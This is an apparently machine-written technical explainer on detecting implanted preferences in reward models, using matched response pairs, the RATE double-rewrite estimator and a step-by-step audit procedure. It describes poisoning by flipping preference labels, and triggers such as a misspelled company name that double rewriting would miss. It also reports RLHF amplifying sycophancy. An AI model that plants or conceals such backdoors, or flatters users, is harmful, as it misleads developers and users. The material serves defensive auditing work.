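# Counterfactual response pairs for probing reward models for implanted preferences

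## Reward models, implanted preferences and the reward difference

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to estimate how good a person would judge the response to be. Companies use reward models late in the training of a language model, when they need far more judgements than they could pay people to make. The language model then learns to write responses that score well. Someone who tampers with the reward model's training data to make it favour a phrase, a company, a sentiment or longer responses may therefore cause the language model to favour the same thing.

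Counterfactual response pairs are a simple way to check a reward model for an implanted preference. An auditor takes a response, writes a second version that differs only in the suspected feature, scores both and subtracts one score from the other. The auditor only needs to be able to submit text and read scores. Interpreting the difference is harder, because reward models that nobody has tampered with also react to phrases, tone and length. Two kinds of research are relevant here. In poisoning experiments, researchers corrupt a reward model on purpose, so they know what it should favour. In studies of accidental bias, they test ordinary reward models for unintended preferences. Most of the measuring tools come from this second kind of research.

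### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI described what became the usual method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which are training examples with one prompt and two responses, one labelled as better. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. To build the reward model, OpenAI removed the fine-tuned model's final layer, which produces words, and trained the rest to output a single number.

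The training rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write R(x, a) for the score of response a to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers a to b is then

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(R(x, a) − R(x, b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The formula gives a response a 50% probability of being preferred if the two scores are equal, 88% if it leads by 2 points, and 12% if it trails by 2 points. For each preference pair, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the human's choice. The penalty is 0.13 for a pair that the reward model orders correctly by 2 points and 2.13 for one it orders wrongly by 2 points, so training concentrates on the pairs it orders wrongly.

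This penalty doesn't depend on why people chose one response over another, so rewarding any feature that appears more often in the preferred responses lowers it. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists length, formatting and template-like expressions among the superficial cues that reward models exploit in this way. An attacker can use the same mechanism, and only has to arrange for responses with the chosen feature to be preferred.

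In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish the scoring models just described from generative reward models, in which a language model judges the responses directly, and from language models trained by direct preference optimisation, from which the auditor derives an implicit reward. The paired check works on any of these that produces a score. If a judge only chooses between two responses, the auditor can count wins but cannot measure a reward difference.

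Developers use a reward model's scores mainly in two ways. They can update the language model by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of high-scoring responses while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Or they can leave the language model unchanged, draw N responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a closed form for the ideal result of reinforcement learning. The new probability of a response is its old probability times e^(β·reward), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where β measures how hard the training pushes. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows why a small, consistent bonus in the reward matters.

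### Implanted preferences

An implanted preference is a tendency to reward some feature that a reward model has because someone deliberately put it there, usually by altering the training data. The attacker might swap the labels on existing preference pairs, or add new pairs in which the response with the feature always wins. *GREAT* (2025), a paper on attacks of this kind, cites earlier experiments in which corrupting 1–5% of the data was enough to steer a model's behaviour. In *SAFER* (2025), researchers flipped 0.5–5% of preference labels, choosing pairs to damage the reward model's judgement of safety but not its general ability.

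Ordinary test accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs that a reward model orders as people did. An implanted preference can leave it unchanged, because few test pairs depend on the planted feature. Similarly, for accidental biases, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that retraining reward models to favour length, jargon and vagueness less left their average scores on the RewardBench benchmark essentially unchanged.

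An auditor therefore has to test for the suspected feature itself, called the candidate attribute, such as a phrase, an entity, a sentiment or extra length. The method is limited because the auditor has to name this attribute in advance.

### The matched pair and the reward difference

A matched pair is two versions of one response, or of one prompt, that are as similar as possible except for the candidate attribute. The reward difference is the score of the version with the attribute minus the score of the version without it.

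Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. The original response recommends a descaling product, and the edited version names a particular company as its maker. The reward model scores the original 1.2 and the edited version 2.0, so the reward difference is 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the edited version would win sigmoid(0.8), or about 69%, of comparisons. Under the idealised training formula with β = 1, training would multiply the ratio of the edited version's probability to the original's by e^0.8, or about 2.2.

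The 69% is best treated as the reward difference converted to a probability scale. It describes the reward model and is little evidence of what real people prefer, since they may not care at all which company makes the product. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that reward scores in general need a further calibration step before they can serve as probabilities.

Only the difference between the scores of 1.2 and 2.0 is meaningful. Adding 100 to both still gives 69% in the formula, so preference pairs cannot determine where zero lies. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), even unlimited data can recover the true reward only up to an added constant. Developers set the zero point themselves. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero. The training method in *Not All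 Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) adds a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls them towards opposite sides of zero. A positive score alone therefore doesn't show that a reward model favours a response.

People only compare responses to the same prompt, so the unknown constant can also differ from one prompt to the next. Subtracting one reward from another removes the constant only when both responses answer the same prompt.

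This matters when the candidate attribute is in the prompt, as with a trigger word that an attacker expects users to type. Inserting the word may shift every score for that prompt for reasons unrelated to the implanted preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) accounts for this by checking the order of two responses. Its procedure starts with a preference pair that the reward model orders correctly, inserts the trigger into the shared prompt just before the assistant's turn, and rescores the unchanged responses. A reversed order counts as confirmation of the backdoor. A more sensitive version would measure how much the gap between the two scores changed, known as a second difference, whether or not the order reversed.

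One pair proves little, since any single response has its peculiarities. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, a study of accidental bias, average over many:

R(A) = E[R(x, y with A) − R(x, y without A)]

Here A is the attribute, y is a response, and E is the average, taken first over the pairs for each prompt and then over prompts. If three prompts have average differences of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.3, then R(A) is 0.2.

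The formula's result depends on which prompts someone chooses, so it is less objective than it looks. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B, an ordinary reward model, gave lists a strong bonus on requests for how-to guides but none on a broad mixture of prompts. Averaging over a broad mixture could similarly hide an implanted preference tied to one topic.

The choice of starting responses matters too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) treats adding an attribute to responses that lack it and removing it from responses that have it as separate measurements, and found that the two can differ substantially. For example, adding praise to a curt answer may raise its score, while deleting praise from a warm answer may not lower its score. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which generates explanations of a reward model's choices, tests each explanation by adding the behaviour to the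 lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. It treats success in both tests as stronger evidence than success in only one. An auditor could apply the same rule with little extra work.

### Three summaries that can disagree

An auditor can summarize a set of matched pairs by the mean reward difference, by the win rate (the share of pairs in which the version with the attribute scores higher), or by the share of pairs whose difference exceeds a high threshold set beforehand. The table gives invented results for three edits, each tried on 100 pairs with the same reward model and a threshold of 3 points.

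| Pattern | Reward differences | Mean difference | Win rate | Share above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady small bonus | 80 pairs at +0.3, 20 at −0.2 | +0.20 | 80% | 0% |
| Small bonus, occasional heavy penalty | 90 pairs at +0.2, 10 at −3.0 | −0.12 | 90% | 0% |
| Small penalty, rare jackpot | 95 pairs at −0.1, 5 at +5.9 | +0.20 | 5% | 5% |

The steady bonus and the rare jackpot have the same mean reward difference but nearly opposite win rates, and the edit with the highest win rate has a negative mean. An auditor who reported only win rates would find no problem with the jackpot edit, even though a preference that an attacker tied to a narrow class of prompts should produce roughly the same pattern.

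A similar problem occurs with real scores. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) used ordinary reward models to score pairs of sentences about occupations that differed only in a pronoun. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, ranked the female version above the male in about 65% of pairs, based on the log-odds they report. Its mean difference per occupation was −1.175, favoring the male version, with a 95% interval from −10.63 to 7.88. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, since the interval includes zero and the mean covers only half of the pairs. But they show how a few very large differences can make a mean almost uninformative while the win rate is quite clear.

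Which summary to trust depends partly on how the developer will use the scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that when optimisation is weak, whether a behaviour becomes more or less common depends on the mean gap in reward between responses that show it and responses that do not. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring responses dominate because a response's weight grows exponentially with its reward. With β = 1, a bonus of 0.3 multiplies a response's relative weight by about 1.35, and a bonus of 5.9 multiplies it by 365. Best-of-N behaves similarly as N grows, because it keeps only the highest-scoring response. The mean is therefore suited to forecasting the effects of light training, while the share of very large differences is a warning about heavy training. The win rate is not linked as directly to the effects of training, but it resists outliers and works for judges that give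 no scores.

Counting only how often edits reverse a preference loses information about how much they change the score. For each edit to the preferred response in a preference pair, Liu and colleagues measure how much its margin over the rejected response changes and whether the order flips. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 0.8 points flips a pair with a margin of 0.5 but not one with a margin of 3. A low flip count may therefore mean only that the auditor picked pairs with large margins.

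Converting scores to probabilities before averaging reduces the influence of outliers, but it also hides most of an edit's effect on pairs whose margin is already large. Zang and colleagues use this conversion when they test ordinary reward models against typos, format changes and similar disturbances. For each preference pair, they compute the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins, before and after disturbing the text. A margin that grows from 0 to 1 raises this probability from 50% to 73%, but one that grows from 5 to 6 raises it by less than half a percentage point. For an audit, it seems better to keep the raw differences and report the mean, the win rate and the tail together, with the threshold for the tail fixed before scoring.

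### Comparing one reward model with another

An auditor will often want to score the same pairs with a second reward model believed to be clean, because untampered models also have preferences. The two models' raw scores can't be compared directly. Subtracting one score from the other within each pair removes the model's zero point, but the resulting difference still depends on the spread of that model's scores.

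In their pronoun test, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found an average absolute reward difference per occupation of 26.975 for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM. They attribute this gap of four orders of magnitude to the two models' different scales, not to a difference in bias. Taken literally, the Bradley–Terry formula would convert a difference of 27 into odds of about 500 billion to one in favor of one pronoun over the other.

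The formula fixes the unit in principle, because doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities. In practice, the spread of scores also depends on the training objective, label noise and length of training, and some reward models do not use the formula alone. ArmoRM predicts 19 qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and combines them into one score. Its scores run from about 0.04 to 0.17 in the sample responses that Reber and colleagues print, so the kettle example's difference of 0.8 would be several times that range.

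One remedy is to divide the reward difference by the standard deviation of scores among responses to the same prompt. For the kettle question, the auditor could sample and score 16 ordinary responses to estimate it. If the standard deviation is 1.6, the company name raises the score by half a standard deviation. Suppose a second reward model gives a raw difference of only 0.02, but its scores for the same 16 responses have a standard deviation of 0.02. The name then raises the score by a full standard deviation, twice the effect in the first model. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change the result.

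This standardised difference is also close to the advantage that the attribute would bring within a group of responses in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). During training, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), a robotics paper, gives the formula with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. The mean cancels between the two versions in a matched pair, leaving their reward difference divided by the standard deviation.

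Dividing the reward difference by the spread in scores across sampled responses can mislead when those responses are nearly alike, because a tiny spread inflates any difference. Both reward models should score the same sampled responses, and prompts with almost no spread are worth checking by hand.

Another common standardised measure is the paired version of Cohen's d, which Zang and colleagues apply to their differences in probability. It divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences, so it measures how consistent an edit's effect is. An edit that adds between 0.009 and 0.011 to every score has a very large d, even if the bonus is trivial next to the ordinary variation between responses. The test statistic for significance equals d times the square root of the number of pairs, so a d of 0.1 gives 1 with 100 pairs and 5 with 2,500. More pairs make a faint effect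 more certain without making it larger. Zang and colleagues' procedure therefore flags a weakness only when an effect passes both a significance test and a minimum size.

### Why unrelated responses will not do

Editing responses takes more work than sorting existing ones by whether they mention the company and comparing average scores, but the sorted groups also differ in other ways. Reber and colleagues give the example of a data set in which negative responses also happen to contain more typos. Comparing average scores by sentiment would then show an effect of sentiment even for a reward model that penalizes typos and is unaffected by sentiment.

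Researchers demonstrated the problem with a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, treating its output as a reward. Length should hardly affect such a score. They then selected reviews so that length and positive sentiment became more closely correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The simple comparison of long with short reviews showed a growing effect of length, although the classifier had not changed. Estimates from rewritten pairs stayed near zero. Rewriting also makes unintended changes, such as silently correcting typos, which must be corrected for as well.

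The unmatched comparison is still useful for predicting behaviour. Wang and colleagues give it as an alternative definition of bias, as the average reward of a language model's own responses that have the attribute minus the average reward of those that lack it. They set it aside because responses with a rare attribute are hard to sample. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the same difference determines how weak optimisation shifts behaviour. They studied sycophancy, an accidental bias, by having a model write 64 responses endorsing a user's false belief and 64 correcting it for each prompt. The endorsing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection then made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. The two sets of responses surely differed in more than agreement, but this hardly matters for predicting behaviour because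 training selects whole responses.

An auditor looking for an implanted preference wants to know how much naming a particular company changes the score by itself. If responses that name the company score higher because they also tend to be longer and more specific, a language model trained on those scores may learn to name the company even though nobody has tampered with anything. A matched pair holds length and detail fixed, so the difference in reward between the two responses measures the effect of the name alone.

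## Building a matched pair

To change the tone of a response, or the company it names, an auditor has to change its words, which alters other things too. Every matched pair therefore differs in more than the candidate attribute. To build a good pair, the auditor has to decide which extra differences are acceptable, prevent the others where possible, and measure what remains.

### What "differs only in the attribute" can mean

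Researchers define a matched pair differently. Reber and colleagues want two responses that differ in only one respect, so a pair that differs in helpfulness has the same style, sentiment and topic. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues use a looser definition in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2026), where they train reward models to ignore superficial features. They change one attribute, allow any changes that result from it, and hold everything else constant. They consider it intractable to produce such texts exactly, so they use a language model to approximate them. In one example, the model makes an answer about global warming more accurate by adding explanation, which also makes it longer.

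Under the looser definition, two responses can still match after the auditor adds a company name to one of them, but under the strict definition they cannot. Suppose the auditor changes "Add a descaling tablet and wait an hour" to "Add a Brightwell descaling tablet and wait an hour", where Brightwell is an invented company. The new version is one word longer and more specific, so the pair fails the strict definition. Any inserted name would fail it too, because it would add length, and cutting a word elsewhere to restore the length would change something else. The looser definition allows the pair because it treats the extra word and detail as part of the effect of naming a company.

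The auditor can also write a third version that names another invented company, Larkfield. Comparing the Brightwell and Larkfield versions holds length and detail fixed, so it isolates a preference for one company over the other. It can't show whether the reward model favours company names in general.

Sentiment is harder, because reversing it usually changes what a response claims. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a reviewer gives a film 2 "instead of a 1" and calls it the worst movie. The rewriter changed "worst" to "best" but kept the rating, so the review now praises a film it rates 2. Changing the rating too would make the review coherent, but the two versions would then differ on a fact.

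Reversing the sentiment of a factual answer can also change its claim, and the reward model may be reacting to that change. In another example from Reber and colleagues, the original answer lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do, while the negative version lists what it is "unable to" do. The ArmoRM score falls from 0.107 to 0.039, probably in large part because the negative version answers the user's question less well. A cleaner test of tone would compare "Happily, this takes an hour" with "Annoyingly, this takes an hour", which make the same factual claim. Some texts have no sentiment to reverse. When Reber and colleagues had a neutral question about folding clothes rewritten twice, the result included a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They therefore use only data sets in which the attribute is consistently well defined.

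*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem in terms of causal inference. Every edit to a text is a compound treatment because it combines the attribute with the particular words that express it. "A Brightwell tablet", "a tablet made by Brightwell" and "Brightwell's tablet" all name the same company, but a model may respond differently to each. The effect of naming Brightwell therefore has no single value until the auditor specifies the wording.

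Three remedies from the causal literature apply when an edit can be worded in more than one way. A researcher can define the edit so narrowly that only one version is possible, vary the wording and show that the effect is stable, or find conditions under which an average over wordings is meaningful. The narrow definition suits a suspected trigger phrase, because the exact string is being tested. For a suspected preference about a company or a tone, using several wordings is safer.

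Yang and colleagues' experiments show how misleading an edit can be without a comparison. They tested language models that answer questions, not reward models. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. Paraphrasing one sentence in each question, without changing the gender, changed 14.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable. The paraphrase served as a placebo edit, a change of similar size that leaves the suspected attribute alone. In their main method, they first measure the fraction of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) that the targeted edit changes. They then have a language model paraphrase the original while changing nearly the same fraction, within half a percentage point where possible. An auditor can build a placebo version of a response in the same way.

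### Exact edits and templates

The simplest edit inserts or deletes a fixed string. An auditor who suspects a preference for "Hope this helps!" can use a short program to append it to every response. Every other character stays the same, and anyone can repeat the edit exactly. This kind of edit typically fails by producing text that doesn't fit. For example, the phrase is odd after a refusal, and a penalty for oddness could hide a bonus for the phrase. Deletion can also remove something that later text refers to. If the auditor deletes the first sentence of "Brightwell makes good tablets. The company also sells a liquid", the words "the company" no longer refer to anything.

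Liu and colleagues apply rules of this kind at scale to neutralise formatting, verbosity and stock expressions in ordinary preference data. Their program keeps an edited response only if it stays close enough to the original, and edits to mathematics and code must also preserve elements such as numbers. They acknowledge that an edit that passes can still damage useful content or leave some of the cue in place. When no edit of a response passes, they record its sensitivity as zero. This is harmless in their setting because the preference pair keeps its normal weight in training. An auditor who copied the rule would count each failed edit as evidence that the reward model has no preference, so an audit should treat failed edits as missing data.

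A slot template is a sentence with a gap, such as "You can remove limescale with a descaler from ___". The auditor fills the gap with the suspected company and then with others. Templates suit names, pronouns and other interchangeable items. The occupation sentences that Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored work in much the same way, differing only in a pronoun.

Templates usually look little like the responses a reward model scores during training. A one-sentence template may never trigger an implanted preference that operates only in long answers, or only in answers about one subject. The fillers also differ in more than identity, since a famous company has associations and an unusual name may take up more tokens than a common one. Using several comparison names of similar length and fame helps.

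### Rewriting by a language model

Helpfulness, complexity and a warm tone can't be added or removed as a fixed string, so changing them requires rewriting the response. A language model can do this cheaply. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. The typical failure is an unrequested change. GPT-4o corrected typos, for example, and when a response was itself a question, it often answered the question instead of rewriting it, until the researchers added an instruction against this.

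An edit can also change more than the attribute it targets. *RewardExplainer* contains a pair of edits for the attribute "directly answers the question before providing additional context". The user asks why cattle can fly. The weaker response said that cattle have wings but cannot naturally fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. In the stronger response, the rewriter moved the statement that cattle cannot fly to the end of the explanation, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75. The second edit mostly changes the order, whereas the first also gives a muddled response a clear, correct answer. That may be why the first edit changed the score about twice as much, though the two edits also started from different responses.

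Adding an attribute seems to be easier than removing one. The *RewardExplainer* experiments compared rewriting methods on 50 pairs of responses. Language models graded the results from 1 to 10, based on whether the edit succeeded and left the rest of the response unchanged. When the rewriter was told only to add or remove the attribute, one grader gave additions an average of 9.38 and removals 7.97. A second grader's averages were 9.44 and 8.43.

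The researchers then had a language model check, before the rewrite, that the attribute distinguished the two responses and quote the words that expressed it. The rewriter used those quotations to locate the edit. Removals rose to 9.32 and 9.19, while additions barely changed. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the quotations and how much from discarding unsuitable attributes, but both are easy to copy.

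### How RATE estimates the effect of an attribute

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE (rewrite-based attribute treatment estimator), accepts that rewriting has side effects and tries to make them cancel. Let W be 1 for a response that has the attribute and 0 for one that lacks it. Write Y(1) and Y(0) for the two ideal versions of a response, identical except in the attribute, and X for the prompt. The method estimates three averages:

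- The average treatment effect, ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))], covers all responses.
- The average effect on the treated, ATT, is the same average taken only over responses that already had the attribute (W = 1).
- The average effect on the untreated, ATU, is the same average taken only over responses that lacked it (W = 0).

The ATE is the average of the ATT and ATU, weighted by how common each kind of response is. Suppose 20 of 100 responses name Brightwell. If removing the name lowers the scores of those 20 by an average of 0.5 points, and adding it raises the scores of the other 80 by an average of 0.1, then the ATE is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. With 80 responses that name Brightwell and 20 that don't, it would be 0.42 for the same reward model. An auditor should therefore report the ATT and ATU separately. The ATU is more relevant if the worry is that training will teach a language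 model to insert the name where it wouldn't otherwise appear.

In practice, the auditor has the original response y and a rewriter. Write Re(y, w) for the rewritten version with the attribute set to w, and y(w) for the ideal version. The rewrite error is then

ε_w = R(x, Re(y, w)) − R(x, y(w)).

The auditor can't measure this error directly, because the ideal version doesn't exist. Comparing the original with a single rewrite leaves the error in the estimate, which is the true effect minus ε_0 if the original had the attribute and the true effect plus ε_1 if it didn't.

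Suppose the attribute has no effect, but the rewriter tidies every text, which raises its score by 0.4 points. Responses that originally had the attribute will show an effect of −0.4, and those that lacked it will show +0.4. These errors cancel if the sample is split evenly between the two. If 20 responses had the attribute and 80 lacked it, the auditor would report an effect of +0.24. If the auditor only ever adds the attribute, the reported effect would be the full +0.4.

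RATE rewrites the response a second time to restore the attribute's original value, and then compares the two rewrites with each other. The original response drops out of the calculation:

- If y had the attribute, the estimate is R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)).
- If y lacked it, the estimate is R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so both carry the 0.4 points for tidying and the subtraction removes it.

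### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. They describe a response by its attribute W, by features Z that the rewriter never touches, such as the language, and by features ξ that it may alter, such as spelling. The first assumption is that rewriting replaces ξ with a random draw from a distribution that doesn't depend on the direction of the rewrite. A rewriter that always fixes typos satisfies it. The second is that the reward splits into two parts, one depending on W and Z and the other on ξ alone:

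R = R_WZ(x, W, Z) + R_ξ(x, ξ).

In the proof, the part that depends on ξ has the same expected value in both rewrites, so it cancels on average, leaving R_WZ(x, 1, Z) − R_WZ(x, 0, Z), the effect of the attribute. If rewards are bounded and responses of both kinds are sampled independently, the estimates are correct on average, and their error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. The researchers present the theorem only as proof that the method can work under some conditions. It does not guarantee that any particular rewriter meets them.

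The first assumption fails when side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, making the criminal justice answer negative also makes it worse, and making it positive again repairs it. ArmoRM scores the second rewrite 0.109, so the double-rewrite estimate is 0.070, about the same as the single-rewrite estimate of 0.068. Rewriting twice therefore does not separate tone from the changed claim here. The lower grades for removals in *RewardExplainer* suggest that rewriters often behave differently when adding an attribute than when removing it, although those grades also count failures to remove the attribute.

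The assumption also requires the second rewrite to behave like the first, even though it starts from altered text. This can fail badly when the first rewrite deletes information. In one of Reber and colleagues' samples, a user asks for hits from the early 2000s and the original response names five songs. When asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o wrote only "Here are some songs from the 2000s". When asked to make it helpful again, it wrote a friendlier introduction but still named no songs. The three responses scored 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068, in that order. The estimated effect is 0.043 with a single rewrite but only 0.009 with the double rewrite, because the second rewrite did not restore the song names.

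Better rewriters should lose less of the original. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had language models make complicated changes to work documents, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category, and then reverse them. After one round trip, GPT-4o's documents scored 45.6 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, compared with 94.3 for GPT 5.4 and 96.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These documents ran to thousands of tokens, and changing the tone of a chat response is much easier, so the scores are a poor guide to how much would be lost in an audit, but they show that the choice of rewriter can matter a great deal.

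The second assumption fails when a side effect interacts with the attribute. If a reward model gives a bonus for naming a company, but only when the response is messily typed, comparing two tidy rewrites will not reveal the bonus. RATE measures the effect of an attribute in text that looks edited by a language model, which may be the wrong kind of text for detecting an implanted preference.

### The test with typos

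To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute whose true effect they already knew. The attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make almost no difference to a reward model. They then added typos to a share of the words in the reviews that started with a vowel and left the other reviews clean. They used an unmodified reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1.

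One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite started with "It" again, kept the corrected spelling and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites shows no difference.

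The averages over many reviews followed the same pattern. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, and so did the simple comparison of reviews that started with a vowel and reviews that didn't. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

This is strong evidence that double rewriting removes one common side effect, but an estimator that wiped out every effect would also pass a test in which the true effect is zero. A further experiment partly addresses this problem by estimating the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, which the researchers expected to be positive. They made helpful responses in the sample increasingly likely to be complex as well, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed much closer to constant than the simple comparison did. The true effect of helpfulness is unknown, so the experiment shows that the estimate is stable but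 not that it is the right size.

### When double rewriting hides an implanted preference

RATE discards the effects of any changes the rewriter makes without being asked. This usually helps in a study of accidental bias, but an attacker might have chosen a feature that the rewriter changes this way as a trigger. Suppose someone has trained a reward model to add 3 points whenever a response contains "Brightwel", with one l. The auditor suspects a preference for the company and has a language model remove the name and then restore it. The rewriter corrects a few other typos, which adds 0.4 points, and restores the name with its correct spelling. The correctly spelled name has no effect on the score, so RATE misses the trigger.

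| Text | Company name | Other typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Brightwel | present | 4.0 |
| First rewrite | none | corrected | 1.4 |
| Second rewrite | Brightwell | corrected | 1.4 |

The single rewrite gives a difference of 2.6, close to the true bonus of 3. The double rewrite gives zero, because neither of the texts it compares contains the trigger. It also gives zero for a trigger made of odd spacing if the rewriter normalises the spacing. Under RATE's assumptions, the trigger belongs to ξ, so the method removes it by design.

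A trigger's effect can also cancel when the trigger remains in both rewrites. In a longer review that Reber and colleagues print in full, GPT-4o changed only the first sentence, fixing the typos there but leaving dozens of others, including "movei", in both rewrites. A misspelled trigger in the unchanged part of that review would have added the same bonus to both scores, so the difference would again have been zero.

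An auditor who has all three texts can compare the original with the second rewrite to catch a trigger that the rewriter corrected. Both have the same value of the candidate attribute, so a large gap between their scores must come from something else. Fixing typos normally raises the score, as it did for the film review. If the second rewrite scores much lower than the original, 1.4 against 4.0 in this example, either the rewriter removed useful content or the reward model favours something that the rewriter corrected. The auditor can list the differences between the two texts and reverse them one at a time with exact edits. To find a trigger that survived in both rewrites, the auditor has to suspect it and edit it directly.

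### How Wang and colleagues build and check their pairs

In their study of accidental bias, Wang and colleagues put most of their effort into preventing side effects and checking for them. They ask the rewriter for a "minimal, targeted" modification that keeps everything else in the response the same, naming length, style and tone by default. For formatting attributes, they also tell it to preserve the facts and the rest of the formatting. The rewriter must not fix mistakes, harmful content or anything else that could be better, unless the edit strictly requires it. This rule is meant to prevent the silent corrections that cause trouble for both single and double rewriting.

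The researchers used rewriters from three companies: GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic and Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI. Three models are less likely to share a quirk than one is to have it, so an effect that appears with all of them is more likely to come from the attribute. To save money, the researchers used only GPT-5-mini while searching for biases, then added the other two to confirm the results.

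They formally define a pair as two rewrites of a response, one with the attribute and one without. In practice, they usually compare the original response with a single rewrite that adds the attribute, reasoning that most originals lack it. This halves the rewriting but leaves the single-rewrite error in the results. They then run four checks on the pairs.

The first is whether the rewrite succeeded, which they test by having GPT-5-mini judge whether the attribute is present before and after. The share of responses ending with "Hope this helps!" rose from 0% to 99.7%, and the share with triple spaces between words from 0% to 99.2%. The weakest result was for long, multi-sentence bullet points in answers about TikTok videos, which rose only from 29.7% to 77.3%. When the rewrite adds the attribute to only some responses, the average reward difference understates the attribute's effect. If the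 attribute adds a fixed bonus b and nothing else matters, the average difference for those bullet points will be (0.773 − 0.297) × b, just under half of b.

They also compare three rewriters. The reward differences from each pair of rewriters were positively correlated across responses, and the overall distributions were similar for most of the four attributes they plotted. This makes it less likely that one model's quirks explain a result, but it can't rule out a habit that all three share, such as correcting spelling, which could skew their results in the same direction.

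For the third check, GPT-5-mini grades each pair from 1 to 10. A 10 means the two responses differ only in the attribute, and a 4 or 5 means the rewrite made several unnecessary changes. The vast majority of pairs scored 9 or 10. Finally, a language model guesses the intended attribute from an original and its rewrite, and a second model rates how close the guess came. The guess was essentially right in the vast majority of cases. This check is good at catching edits whose most obvious effect isn't the intended one, though it could still miss a small side effect.

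Some of the published pairs still have visible side effects. In one, the attribute is describing common mistakes that lead to the discovery of an unethical activity. The original response to a request for help sneaking into a concert is "I can't fulfill that request." The rewritten version adds a sentence about nervous behaviour and mismatched credentials, which takes it from 5 words to 29 and turns a plain refusal into one that gives some of the information. In another pair, the rewriter had to add a quotation from an official source. It took the assistant's own statement that it couldn't verify something and attributed it to a game company.

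Wang and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee that only the attribute changes. Grades from a language model are also weaker evidence than they look. Laban and colleagues compared general similarity measures, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, with their own specialised measures, and found that the general ones explained at most 25% of the variation. An auditor should therefore also compare the texts mechanically and read a sample.

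### A procedure for an auditor

The steps below combine these methods. The auditor should choose the pairs before looking at any scores, because discarding "bad" pairs afterwards makes it easy to keep only those that support a suspicion.

1. Write down the candidate attribute and what the other version will contain instead, such as no company or a different company. List the changes that the attribute makes unavoidable, such as one extra word.
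2. Collect ordinary responses to the prompts of interest, including some that already have the attribute if possible. Set aside those in which the attribute makes no sense.
3. Choose the most exact edit that works. Use a fixed string for a phrase, a misspelling or odd spacing, and a slot for a name, preferably inside real responses. Keep language-model rewriting for attributes such as tone that no string can capture.
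4. When rewriting, quote the words that the rewriter should change, and tell it to leave errors, spelling and spacing alone elsewhere. Use at least two rewriters from different companies and, for anything except a fixed string, more than one wording of the attribute.
5. Have each rewriter reverse its own edit, and keep the original, the first rewrite and the second rewrite.
6. Make a placebo version of each original that changes about as many tokens without touching the attribute.
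7. Run a program that lists every difference between the texts and flags changes in length, numbers, spelling and spacing. Check that the attribute is present in one version and absent from the other, and have a model that doesn't know the attribute guess it. Read at least a few dozen pairs in full. Record failed edits as missing and report how many there were.
8. Score all the versions under the same prompt. Report the single-rewrite and double-rewrite differences separately for responses that had the attribute and responses that lacked it, alongside the placebo difference.
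9. Compare the score of each original with that of its second rewrite. Where the gap is large, restore the rewriter's unrequested changes one at a time with exact edits until the score returns.

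## How untampered reward models react to the same edits

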